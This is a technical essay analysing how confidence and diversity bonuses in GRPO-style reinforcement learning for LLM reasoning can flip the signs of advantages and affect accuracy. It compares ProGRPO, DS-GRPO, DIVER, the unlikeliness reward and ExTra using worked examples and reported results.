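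### A group in which a wrong answer flips

For example, a group of eight responses might contain one correct response with confidence 0.75, six incorrect responses with confidence 0.65, and one incorrect response with confidence 0.15. The group's mean confidence is then 0.60.

| Response | Confidence | GRPO | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.7$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.75 | 2.646 | 2.601 | 2.541 | 2.496 |
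| Incorrect (six) | 0.65 | −0.378 | −0.393 | −0.413 | −0.428 |
| Incorrect (one) | 0.15 | −0.378 | −0.243 | −0.063 | +0.072 |

The unconfident error loses about a third of its penalty at $\alpha = 0.3$ and most of it at 0.7. The penalty reaches zero at 0.84, and at 1.0 training reinforces the error. Meanwhile, the six confident errors get slightly heavier penalties than under GRPO.

A gap of 0.45 is probably rare. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. The average rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001 (standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.03). ProGRPO's score should spread more widely because it covers only the least likely fifth of the tokens. If its standard deviation is twice the 0.08 measured before training, an incorrect response one standard deviation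 below the mean gains about 0.05 at $\alpha = 0.3$. That cuts the lightest penalty in a group of eight by 12% and the others by much less.

*ICPO* (2025), which adds a capped bonus for low-probability responses to the reward, contains a worked example of similar size. Two of five responses are correct, so each error starts with an advantage of −0.816. The bonus changes this to −0.800 for the two less confident errors and −0.899 for the most confident one. The penalty on the less confident errors shrinks by about 2%, and no error comes close to a positive advantage.

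ProGRPO's algorithm uses the prompt's confidence as the reference instead of the group mean. If the prompt's confidence is 0.25, the unconfident error has an advantage of −0.278 at $\alpha = 1.0$, so its sign does not flip. But the change of reference lowers every advantage in the group by 0.35, so the average is now −0.35 and the error is still 0.072 above it. By baseline invariance, the exact average update is the same as with the group mean, and it raises the error's probability. Training can therefore favour an error with a negative advantage, because the sign no longer shows whether a response is above the group average.

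### Confident correct responses can flip too

When a prompt is easy, the added term can also make a correct response's advantage negative. Suppose seven of eight responses are correct, so each has a GRPO advantage of +0.378. One of them has confidence 0.95, the other six have 0.45, and the incorrect response has 0.35. The mean confidence is 0.50, so the most confident response is 0.45 above it. Its advantage falls to +0.243 at $\alpha = 0.3$, +0.063 at $\alpha = 0.7$ and −0.072 at $\alpha = 1.0$. In a group of 64 with 63 correct responses, a correct response that is 0.45 above the mean has an advantage of −0.009 even at $\alpha = 0.3$.

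The safe value of $\alpha$ is therefore the same for both kinds of flip. Other added terms carry the same risk. *GDEPO* (2026) proves that a correct response can receive a negative advantage when a trainer adds other rewards to the reward for correctness before standardising. This happens whenever the response's total reward is below the group's average.

Suppressing a confident correct response is less worrying than reinforcing an error, because the term is meant to hold back over-optimised paths. In the example, the probability that the confident response loses goes to the six other correct responses, because the incorrect one still has an advantage of about −2.5 at $\alpha = 1.0$. However, the policy may shift from a reliable method to less reliable ones that happened to work this time.

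### Does accuracy still rise?

A sign flip on one response doesn't necessarily make the policy less accurate. None of the papers above calculates the effect on total accuracy, but the calculation is short for an idealised policy.

Start with a softmax policy that has a separate logit for each response, exact averages and natural-gradient updates. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that each update then multiplies an action's probability by the exponential of the step size times its advantage, and rescales the results to sum to one. With small steps, the probability of response $i$ changes at the rate

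$$\frac{d\pi_i}{dt} = \pi_i\,(\tilde A_i - \bar A),$$

where $\bar A$ is the policy's average shaped advantage. Write $V$, as before, for the pass rate. Adding up the rates of all correct responses gives $V(1-V)$ times the difference between the mean shaped advantage of correct responses and that of incorrect ones. In plain GRPO this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-V}{V}} + \sqrt{\frac{V}{1-V}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{V(1-V)}}.$$

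The confidence term adds $\alpha$ times the difference in mean confidence. The reference drops out, since it is the same for every response, which leaves

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V(1-V)\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{V(1-V)}} + \alpha\,(\bar c_{\text{incorrect}} - \bar c_{\text{correct}})\right].$$

The fraction in the brackets has a minimum of 2, which it reaches at a pass rate of one half. The difference in mean confidence can't fall below −1. So the pass rate rises for every $\alpha$ below 2. This bound is far above the values of $\alpha$ at which the advantages of individual incorrect responses start to change sign.

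The group of eight shows how both results can hold at once. If its eight responses are the whole policy, each with probability 12.5%, one natural-gradient step of size 0.1 under GRPO raises the correct response to 16.2% and lowers each error to 12.0%. With $\alpha = 1.0$, the same step raises the correct response to 16.0%, lowers each of the six confident errors to 11.9%, and raises the unconfident error slightly, to 12.53%. The unconfident error gains probability from the other errors, and accuracy rises almost as much as under GRPO.

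The gain is also temporary, because the penalty on errors grows as the pass rate rises. If the confidence gap stays at 0.45, the flipped error starts losing probability again once the pass rate exceeds 16.8%, which takes one more step. Reinforcement should also raise the error's confidence, which narrows the gap and shrinks the error's bonus.

At ProGRPO's own $\alpha$, the added term slows accuracy growth very slightly in this model. If the average confidence of correct responses is 0.1 higher than that of incorrect ones, the term subtracts 0.03 from a bracket that is never below 2, so accuracy grows at most 1.5% more slowly.

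### Under the plain gradient

The guarantee up to $\alpha = 2$ depends on the natural gradient. Under the plain gradient, response $i$ contributes

$$\pi_i^2\,(r_i - V)(\tilde A_i - \bar A)$$

to the change in the pass rate. If every correct response has an above-average shaped advantage and every incorrect one a below-average one, all the contributions are positive and accuracy rises. After a flip the contribution turns negative, and the squared probability means that a flip on a common error counts heavily.

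Accuracy can then fall even at $\alpha = 0.3$. Suppose a policy gives one short wrong answer 30% of the time. Correct solutions make up 1%, split among a hundred long responses with probability 0.0001 each. The other 69% is spread over so many wrong responses that each has negligible probability. Let the short answer have a confidence of 0.30 and every other response 0.90, for an average of 0.72. With exact averages, wrong answers have an advantage of −0.10 before the confidence term is added, and the term raises the short answer's advantage to +0.03. Each correct solution has a much larger advantage, 9.9, but the short answer is 3,000 times as likely as any one of them. Accuracy therefore falls, whereas it would have risen under plain GRPO.

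This requires an unusual policy, because the wrong answer must be very common even though the policy gives it with unusually low confidence, and common responses tend to be confident. The example still shows why a bound that prevents flips is useful. Such a bound protects accuracy under both update rules, while the looser bound of 2 protects it under only one.

### Small groups, clipping and shared parameters

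Training on small groups makes the added term less likely to flip the penalty on an incorrect response into a reward. At a pass rate of 1%, exact averages would give a penalty of −0.10, which $\alpha = 0.3$ and a gap of 0.45 would flip. But 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response, so they have no effect. Nearly all the rest contain exactly one, and the penalty there is −0.378, which is too large to flip. Groups of 64 are mixed 47% of the time, and 72% of those mixed groups have a single correct response, the case in which the penalty flips. Larger groups are more likely to include rare correct solutions, but they also make a fixed $\alpha$ more likely to flip the penalty.

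The update also directly reinforces only the incorrect responses that were sampled. A long, low-confidence response is so improbable that the policy will almost certainly never generate it again word for word. The update can therefore do lasting harm only by changing parameters that also affect other responses.

Clipping limits how far a flip can push a token's probability, but the flip replaces a lower limit with an upper one. Suppose a token in an incorrect response had a probability of 0.15 when the policy sampled it. Under ProGRPO's limits, a penalty stops lowering that probability once it reaches 0.12. After a flip, the update can instead keep raising it until it reaches 0.192.

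Shared parameters are the largest departure from the idealised model, and they can help or hurt. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses to a question, applied one GRPO update, recorded the change in the log-likelihood of the correct responses, and reset the model before the next question. For some questions, correct responses became less likely. When Deng and colleagues set all negative advantages to zero, many of those questions showed gains several times as large. The smallest changes occurred where the incorrect responses were nearly right, or had the right answer in the wrong format, so that penalising them also penalised steps that correct responses use.

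So even plain GRPO can lower the probability of correct responses to a prompt, which the idealised model rules out, and a lighter penalty is sometimes an improvement. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) makes this point about unlikely incorrect responses, which ProGRPO penalises less. In its theoretical analysis, penalising an unlikely incorrect response lowers the probability of similar correct responses more than penalising a likely incorrect one does.

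Incorrect responses still need some penalty. When Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the MATH problems without negative advantages, average performance was 1.3% lower than with GRPO. A positive advantage on an incorrect response reinforces its mistakes along with its sound steps. If a response fails because it divides by a quantity that could be zero, changing its advantage from negative to positive encourages that step on every prompt where the policy might take it.

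### Does low confidence mean that a response is wrong?

In the formula for the pass rate, the confidence term slows learning if correct responses are more confident than incorrect responses to the same prompt, and speeds it up if they are less confident. Much of the evidence on confidence and correctness mixes prompts of different difficulty, so it doesn't show which responses are more confident when the prompt is the same.

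*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers one question correctly nine times out of ten, with a certainty score of one on every response. It answers another question correctly once in ten attempts, with a score of zero every time. If we pick a correct and an incorrect response at random from all twenty, the correct one has the higher score 90% of the time, counting ties as half. But within either question, the score can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones, because it is the same for all ten. ProGRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so the comparison within a question is the one that matters.

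Zhou and colleagues tested five models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, using four measures of certainty averaged over the whole response. Every measure separated easy questions from hard ones better than it separated correct responses from incorrect ones. For GPT-OSS-20B, all four were close to chance at separating correct from incorrect responses to the same question. For both Qwen3 models and the larger of two Gemma 4 models, two measures did better, but the other two, negative entropy and the log-probability of the most likely token, were near or below chance. Only for the smaller Gemma model did every measure separate them comparatively well. None of the four measures exactly matches ProGRPO's score, which uses the probabilities of the sampled tokens and keeps only the lowest fifth.

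Part of the reason is that certainty depends on the kind of text. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation have higher average certainty than words, and that the later pieces of a word have higher certainty than the first. A solution written mostly in equations can therefore have higher certainty than one that explains each step in prose, whether or not it is right. Using only the least likely tokens should reduce this effect, but probably doesn't remove it.

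In other results, confidence is a better indicator of correctness. In *Deep Think with Confidence*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,096 responses to each of 30 competition problems and plotted the confidence of correct and incorrect ones. Correct responses had higher confidence on average. The separation was clearer when confidence was measured over the least confident tenth of the text windows, or over the last 2,048 tokens, than over the whole response. The plots appear to pool the 30 problems, so some of the separation may reflect differences in difficulty between problems.

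Fu and colleagues' voting experiments do compare responses to the same problem, and the results vary by model. From 512 responses to each HMMT 2025 problem, they kept the 10% with the highest confidence in their least confident windows. Compared with a plain majority vote over all 512, this raised accuracy from 69.6% to 79.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, left it at 63.3% for Qwen3-32B, and lowered it from 92.9% to 90.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

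The signal of correctness seems to come late in a response. Wang and colleagues divided responses to AIME 2025 problems into ten equal parts and tracked confidence across them. In all four models they tested, confidence rose more over correct responses than over incorrect ones. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that information about correctness is concentrated near the end, while information about difficulty appears early. ProGRPO's score uses the least likely tokens wherever they occur, so it isn't designed to pick up this late signal.

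Training should make correct responses more likely relative to incorrect ones. *When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) measured how much training had raised each response's log-probability compared with a reference model. After 2,500 to 3,000 steps, the average was higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones by 0.27 in Qwen3-4B and 0.56 in Phi-4-mini. If these figures cover whole responses, as the definition implies, differences of this size barely affect ProGRPO's score. Even if the entire 0.56 fell on the 100 least likely tokens of a 500-token response, the score would rise by only about half a percent.

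For most of the models in these studies, then, low confidence is weak evidence of an error. This limits how much ProGRPO's term harms accuracy, since the term takes little from correct responses as a class. But low confidence is also not a good reason for penalizing an error less, because some low-confidence errors are promising attempts at an unfamiliar method and others are just incoherent text.

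### The coefficient sweep

Li and colleagues trained with four values of $\alpha$ and averaged the scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The scores at 0 and 0.3 come from the Qwen2.5-7B runs described earlier.

| | $\alpha = 0$ (GRPO) | $\alpha = 0.3$ | $\alpha = 0.7$ | $\alpha = 1.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.6% | 43.3% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| Pass@32 | 54.7% | 68.5% | 59.8% | 56.2% |

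The best result comes from the only positive value tested below 0.38, the safe limit for groups of eight. This is consistent with sign flips causing the decline at 0.7 and 1.0, but Li and colleagues offer a broader explanation, that a strong confidence signal dominates the advantage and weakens the supervision from the reward.

The reported results don't include how many advantages changed sign. Raising $\alpha$ also reduces penalties that don't change sign, increases those on confident errors, and widens the differences between correct responses. Because the algorithm uses the prompt as the reference, it's possible that no incorrect response's advantage changed sign. With one correct response in eight and $\alpha = 1.0$, an incorrect response's advantage turns positive only if its confidence is at least 0.38 below the prompt's, which is impossible if the prompt's confidence is 0.25.

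The advantage would have changed sign much more easily on correct responses. With the same prompt and seven correct responses out of eight, the advantage of a correct response with confidence 0.75 falls from +0.378 to −0.122 at $\alpha = 1.0$. Suppressing good answers to easy prompts is therefore at least as plausible a cause of the decline as reinforcing bad answers to hard ones. The sweep includes no $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.3, so we can't tell from it whether the 0.1 in the proof would have worked better. Even at $\alpha = 1.0$, both scores are still slightly above GRPO's.

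### Changing the reference

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with different references, presumably all at $\alpha = 0.3$. The last two columns of the table show the result of applying each version to the incorrect responses in the group of eight with one correct response, again with a prompt confidence of 0.25.

| Term, before multiplying by $\alpha$ | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Error with confidence 0.15 | Error with confidence 0.65 |
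|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 37.6% | 54.7% | −0.378 | −0.378 |
| $1 - c(y)$ | 38.5% | 60.6% | −0.123 | −0.273 |
| $1 - c(x) - c(y)$ | 44.3% | 67.1% | −0.198 | −0.348 |
| $c(x) - c(y)$ | 43.3% | 68.5% | −0.348 | −0.498 |

All three terms contain the same $-c(y)$, so they produce the same differences between responses to the same prompt. With exact averages, they would have the same effect. In practice, using $1 - c(y)$ eliminated nearly all of the Pass@1 gain and more than half of the Pass@32 gain.

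That version of the term is never negative, so it lightens the penalty on every incorrect response. It adds at most 0.3, which is too little to make an incorrect response's advantage positive in a mixed group of eight. If lighter penalties caused the damage, they did so without changing the sign of any advantage. But the term also reinforces every correct response more strongly. In effect it lowers the baseline, which favoured early commitment in Chung and colleagues' bandit problems. The ablation can't separate these explanations.

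Li and colleagues conclude that relative confidence matters and that absolute penalties on confidence don't work as well. The third row of the table fits this poorly, because its term adds the two confidences instead of comparing them, yet it has the highest Pass@1. The table also has no run that uses the group mean as the reference, as Theorem A.4 assumes.

### A direct test of sign flips

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing sign flips directly in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*. They trained models on open-ended tasks such as writing, where a reward model grades each response on a continuous scale, and examined GR³, a method that scales rewards by length to encourage shorter responses. GR³ reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages on average across three sources of grades. When they converted the same grades to zeros and ones, it reversed only 0.3%,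 because small differences in quality no longer decided the sign. Flips should therefore be rarer with a verifier's binary rewards than with graded ones, at least for this kind of shaping.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with GR³ and changed advantages only where the sign had reversed. Unmodified GR³ kept 75.5% of the quality gain from training without length control. Replacing each reversed advantage with zero raised this to 86.8%. Restoring the original sign but keeping the new size gave 83.6%, and restoring the original advantage gave 80.0%. All the runs shortened responses by about the same amount, so the reversals caused part of the lost quality.

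However, preserving the sign of every advantage wasn't enough to keep the full quality gain. Weng and colleagues' own method adds a bonus only to shorter responses that already have a positive advantage, and adapts the size of the bonus to each group. It kept 102% of the quality gain. With a fixed bonus size, it still preserved every sign but kept only 82% of the gain.

The same intervention would help explain the results of ProGRPO's sweep. A trainer could run ProGRPO at $\alpha = 1.0$, set every reversed advantage to zero, and measure how much of the lost Pass@32 is recovered. Zeroing the reversals on correct and incorrect responses in separate runs would show which kind caused the loss.

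## Does giving the bonus only to correct responses solve the problem?

A *correctness gate* gives the diversity bonus only to responses that the verifier marked correct. This removes the most obvious danger, which is rewarding wrong answers for being unusual. But a gated bonus can still lower accuracy if it is too large, and it can suppress good answers if the trainer adds it at the wrong point in the calculation.

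The simplest version adds a bonus $b_i \geq 0$ to the finished GRPO advantage:

$$\tilde A_i = \begin{cases} A_i + b_i & \text{if response } i \text{ is correct,} \\ A_i & \text{if it is incorrect.} \end{cases}$$

In a mixed group, incorrect responses keep their full penalty and correct ones keep a positive advantage, however large the bonus, so no sign can flip. The formula for the growth of the pass rate $V$ under the natural gradient also changes. The difference in mean confidence drops out, and the mean bonus of the correct responses takes its place:

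$$\frac{dV}{dt} = V(1-V)\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{V(1-V)}} + \bar b_{\text{correct}}\right].$$

For this idealised learner, a gated bonus can only speed up the growth of accuracy.

### Differential smoothing

Gai and colleagues derive a gated bonus from the simplified model in which they analysed selection bias. Their method, *differential smoothing*, changes the reward of correct responses and leaves the others alone:

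$$r_{\text{DS}}(y) = \begin{cases} \hat r(y) - \gamma \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct,} \\ \hat r(y) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect.} \end{cases}$$

A log-probability is negative, so subtracting it adds a bonus, which is larger for responses that are less likely under the base model. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best policy gives each correct response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1-\gamma/\beta}\,e^{1/\beta}$ and each incorrect one a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$. The smaller exponent makes the probabilities of the correct responses more even. They are equal at $\gamma = \beta$, and when $\gamma > \beta$, the correct responses that were least likely under the base model become the most likely correct responses.

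The table shows the gate's effect on the geometry problem. It starts from the same probabilities as before (0.30 for coordinates, 0.10 for triangles and 0.60 for wrong answers) and uses $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The last row splits the wrong answers into 600 different responses, each with a probability of 0.001.

| Who gets the bonus | Coordinates | Triangles | All wrong answers | Ratio of the correct pair |
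|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.483 | 0.161 | 0.356 | 3.0 |
| Correct responses only | 0.505 | 0.292 | 0.203 | 1.7 |
| Every response, one wrong answer | 0.477 | 0.275 | 0.248 | 1.7 |
| Every response, 600 wrong answers | 0.070 | 0.040 | 0.890 | 1.7 |

If incorrect responses can also receive the bonus, the harm depends on how many different wrong answers there are. Rare errors receive the largest bonuses, and when there are hundreds of them, training lowers the pass rate from 40% to 11%. The number of different wrong answers has no effect when only correct responses can receive the bonus.

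A second variant also adds $\gamma_n \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ to the reward of incorrect responses. This extra penalty is largest for the least likely errors, which ProGRPO penalizes least. With $\gamma_n = 0.5$, a single wrong answer in the example would end up with 17% of the probability, while 600 wrong answers would end up with less than 1% in total.

### What Theorem 3.4 proves

Gai and colleagues compare the correct-only reward with a bonus for every response in their Theorem 3.4. They assume that the trainer knows the true reward of every possible response. They also require the trained policy to stay within a fixed distance of the base model, measured by KL divergence or by a related measure, $\chi^2$ divergence, in either direction. The theorem states that for any settings of the global bonus that respect this limit, some settings of differential smoothing respect it too and satisfy

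$$V(\pi_{\text{DS}}) \geq V(\pi_{\text{ent}}) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma(\pi_{\text{DS}}) \geq \sigma(\pi_{\text{ent}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ent}}$ is the policy trained with the global bonus and

$$\sigma(\pi) = \frac{\sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi(y)^2 - V(\pi)^2}{V(\pi)^2}.$$

The second inequality is reversed. Gai and colleagues explain that a *lower* $\sigma$ means more diversity. The example confirms this, since $\sigma$ is −0.375 when the ratio of the correct solutions is 3 to 1 and −0.464 when it is 1.7 to 1. As printed, the theorem means that differential smoothing is at most as diverse as the global bonus, but Gai and colleagues claim in the surrounding text that it is more diverse.

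The lemmas in Gai and colleagues' appendix deal only with correctness, and they compare the two methods at settings with the same ratio $\gamma/\beta$. That ratio alone determines how the correct responses share their probability, so $\sigma is equal for both methods. The result is useful because it shows that the gate gives the same variety among correct responses as the global bonus, with at least as much accuracy, but it doesn't show a gain in variety. The proofs also leave out the extra penalty on incorrect responses, although Gai and colleagues say that the theorem extends to it.

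The assumption that rewards are known matters more than the sign. A trainer who knows every correct response can't miss one, so the assumption rules out selection bias, which causes all the concentration in their model. In practice, a response that is never sampled gets no bonus.

### DS-GRPO and its results

The practical algorithm, DS-GRPO, moves the terms from the reward to the advantage and uses the policy that generated the samples in place of the base model:

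$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \begin{cases} -\gamma_p \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct,} \\ +\gamma_n \log \pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is incorrect.} \end{cases}$$

Both terms are positive for correct responses and negative for incorrect ones, so no coefficient can flip the sign of an advantage in a mixed group. The formula has no special rule for groups in which every response gets the same mark. If all the responses were incorrect, it would penalise every one, and the least likely ones most, which would shift probability towards the errors that were already most likely.

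The coefficients are small, 0.01 to 0.03 for $\gamma_p$ and 0.002 to 0.01 for $\gamma_n$, but they multiply the log-probability of a whole response. If a correct response has 500 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.37, the total is −185, and a $\gamma_p$ of 0.01 adds 1.85 to its advantage, more than the 1.00 it would get from GRPO in an evenly split group. A correct response twice as long would get twice the bonus. The bonus shrinks as the policy becomes more certain. At an average of −0.018 per token, it is only 0.09 for 500 tokens.

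Gai and colleagues first tested DS-GRPO on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Its Pass@k was about 4 points higher than GRPO's at every $k$ they plotted. On five mathematics benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.2 to 2.9 points at Pass@1 and from 0.5 to 6.7 points at Pass@64.

A comparison with far more attempts shows where the method helps. The table gives the gain over the untrained model, in points.

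| Attempts | 1 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.5 | +7.5 | +10.3 | +5.1 | −2.6 | −3.8 |
| DS-GRPO | +12.7 | +7.4 | +9.8 | +6.8 | +1.9 | +1.6 |

DS-GRPO scores higher than GRPO with one attempt and with a thousand or more, but GRPO matches or slightly beats it in between. These results are good evidence that DS-GRPO preserves rare solutions, though they don't fit the claim of an improvement at every number of attempts $k$.

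The two halves of the method seem to have different effects. When Gai and colleagues changed the training signal only for correct responses, the gain over GRPO was largest at high $k$. When they changed it only for incorrect responses, results improved at every $k$. Using both worked best. Some of the benefit of DS-GRPO therefore comes from the heavier penalty on errors, so its headline results can't be attributed entirely to the gate.

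### A global entropy bonus helps on some tasks and hurts on others

Gai and colleagues also trained with the older kind of entropy bonus, which is added to the loss and applies to every response. It did better than GRPO on Countdown but worse on MATH500. Rewarding *low* entropy had the opposite effects. They suspected that the effect depended on how many ways a problem can be solved, so they asked a GPT-5 model to count the distinct approaches to 200 problems from each of four tasks.

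| Task | Approaches per problem | Pass@8, GRPO | Pass@8 with entropy bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 78.6% | 72.6% |
| Countdown, three numbers | 6.5 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Countdown, three or four numbers | 15.7 | 73.4% | 76.8% |

This pattern matches the geometry example. Spreading probability over all responses helps when much of it goes to correct ones. But four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and they differ in base model and training settings as well as in number of solutions. All four runs also used a bonus coefficient of 0.05, the largest in Gai and colleagues' sweep, so a smaller one might have done less harm in mathematics.

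*Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that giving the bonus only to correct responses would solve the problem. It also adds an entropy term to the loss, but applies it only to correct responses. The paper justifies this by the term's gradient, which raises the probability of a sampled token if that probability is below $1/e$ (about 0.37) and lowers it otherwise. In correct responses this encourages unusual steps that worked, but in incorrect ones it would work against the penalty by encouraging unusual steps that may have caused the mistake.

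Yao and colleagues' claim that most tokens fall below the threshold is true of the vocabulary, where nearly every token is improbable at any given position, but most of the tokens a model samples have a probability close to 1. The argument therefore applies to a minority of positions, although those are where one solution departs from another.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and averaged Pass@1 over four benchmarks:

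| Entropy term | Coefficient | Average Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.2% |
| Correct responses only | 0.01 | 64.4% |
| Correct responses only | 0.02 | 62.8% |
| Correct responses only | 0.05 | 61.7% |
| All responses | 0.01 | 63.2% |

The gate is worth 1.2 points here. Without it, the small bonus still beat no bonus at all. The size of the term mattered more than the gate: at 0.05, a bonus that went only to correct responses did worse than none. (The abstract's 3.5% improvement is relative, and corresponds to the 2.2 points between the first two rows.)

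### DIVER: bonuses for errors and the effect of standardising

*Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much worse result for ungated bonuses. Its method, DIVER, scores each response by comparing it with the others in its group. One version of the score measures how little the response's wording overlaps with theirs, and another measures the share of its formulas that appear in none of them. DIVER caps the score at 0.65, multiplies it by 0.1 and adds it to the reward of correct responses. The multiplier shrinks during training.

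Hu and colleagues tried giving the bonus to correct responses, to all responses, and to incorrect responses only. Giving it to all responses or only to incorrect ones severely degraded test accuracy and made responses far longer, because a long response has more room for text that differs from the rest. In a fourth run, they gave the bonus to all responses but penalized length, which stopped responses from growing, but accuracy remained poor. They report these results as training curves and don't give final numbers.

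DIVER's bonus never exceeds 0.065, so even the most original wrong answer gets a much smaller reward than a correct one. The bonus can still do so much harm probably because DIVER adds it before GRPO standardises the rewards. Without the gate, DIVER therefore has the same problem with all-incorrect groups as GRPO-S. If seven of eight incorrect responses have a bonus of 0.03 and one has 0.06, their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if the most unusual response had been the only correct one. Shrinking the multiplier doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks with it.

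The gate removes this problem for all-incorrect groups, because every response in them has a reward of zero, but all-correct groups still have it. If eight correct responses have those same bonuses, seven of them get a negative advantage for being slightly less original than the eighth. DIVER's formulas don't prevent this.

Hu and colleagues offer a theorem that the bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, but the reason to trust the gate is the ablation. The theorem treats the bonus as a series of changes in diversity from one token to the next. Those changes add up to the diversity of the finished response, which differs between responses. Two correct answers that used to receive a reward of 1 each might now receive 1.03 and 1.06, so a policy that always writes the first is no longer optimal.

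With the gate in place, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with a combination of DIVER's two diversity measures averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for GRPO with a raised clipping limit. Average Pass@32 was 70.5%, compared with 67.6%. Surprisingly, the GRPO model's responses were more varied by both diversity measures (0.81 against 0.70 for wording). The diversity scores include wrong answers, so a model that fails in many different ways can score highly.

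### The unlikeliness reward

An earlier gated method uses only the order of the responses. He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, rank the $G$ responses in a group from the most likely (rank 1) to the least likely (rank $G$) and set

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta_{\text{rank}}\,\dfrac{G - \text{rank}_i}{G} & \text{if correct,} \\ 0 & \text{if incorrect,} \end{cases}$$

with $\beta_{\text{rank}} = 0.25$. The least likely response gets full marks if it is correct, and likelier ones lose up to a quarter. GRPO then standardises these rewards as usual. In a group of eight with four correct responses, the result might be:

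| Response | Rank | Reward | Advantage | Under plain GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 2 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 5 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 8 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Incorrect (four) | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.00 |

The rarest correct response gets 64% more reinforcement than the most likely one. ProGRPO's confidence term produced a difference of about 9% in a similar group. Using ranks also avoids working with extremely small probabilities.

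A correct response can still get a negative advantage, because its reward can fall below the group mean. He and colleagues say that the verifier's mark still determines the direction of every update because they skip groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect, but this is guaranteed only for incorrect responses, whose reward of zero is always below the mean. Suppose that in a group of 32, the size used in their experiments, 31 responses are correct and the one error is also the least likely response. The mean reward is then 0.85, but the most likely correct response gets only 0.76. Its advantage is −0.54, compared with +0.18 under plain GRPO, and 12 of the 31 correct responses have negative advantages. These sign changes begin when roughly 28 of the 32 responses are correct, so they affect easy prompts.

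He and colleagues ran these experiments on theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT on 9,600 theorems. Plain GRPO improved Pass@k for small $k$ but fell below the starting model for large $k$. To see why, they took correct proofs from the first 800 problems and checked whether training had made each one more likely. It often had for proofs that were already likely, but almost never for the rarest ones. With the unlikeliness reward and two passes over each batch, rare proofs gained probability more often than common ones. Pass@k rose substantially at large $k$, with a small loss at Pass@1 and Pass@2.

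Some of that improvement came from other changes. The runs with the unlikeliness reward also used a KL penalty five times as strong and a second pass over each batch, which helped on its own. He and colleagues suggest that the first pass pushes likely proofs past the clipping limit, so the second pass trains on the rest. The fairest comparison keeps both changes and varies only the reward. In its single run through the data, the model solved 8,008 of the training problems without the reward and 8,065 with it. Plain GRPO solved 7,860.

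The method may not transfer easily. When Gai and colleagues tried it on Countdown, the best value of $\beta_{\text{rank}}$ was 0.05, and at 0.15 or more, training collapsed and accuracy dropped to zero. Flipped signs in mixed groups can't explain the collapse, because with only five responses per group, no correct response could fall below the mean at any value they tried.

### ExTra adds the bonus after standardising

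Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, keep the bonus out of the group statistics. A small separate model turns each response into an embedding, and the trainer compares it with the embeddings of the other correct responses in the group and of the six most recent correct responses to the same prompt. The novelty of a correct response is 1 minus its highest similarity to any of these. Incorrect responses have a novelty of zero. The shaped advantage is

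$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \gamma \cdot \text{novelty}_i,$$

with $\gamma = 1$ and groups of six.

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for adding the bonus after standardising. If it were added before, subtracting the mean would remove any novelty the responses share, and when dividing by the standard deviation, differences in novelty could shrink or distort the reward for being correct. Adding it afterwards also gives $\gamma$ a fixed meaning, which is the extra advantage a completely novel correct response gets over one that repeats an earlier solution.

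Whether the bonus is added before or after standardising matters most in all-correct groups. Suppose five of six correct responses have a novelty of 0.05 and one has 0.20. Adding the bonus before standardising would produce advantages of −0.45 and +2.24, while adding it afterwards gives +0.05 and +0.20. The novel response still gains relative to the others, but its advantage is much smaller and no correct response gets a negative one. Plain GRPO gets no signal from these groups, whereas ExTra gets one even though the policy has already mastered the prompts.

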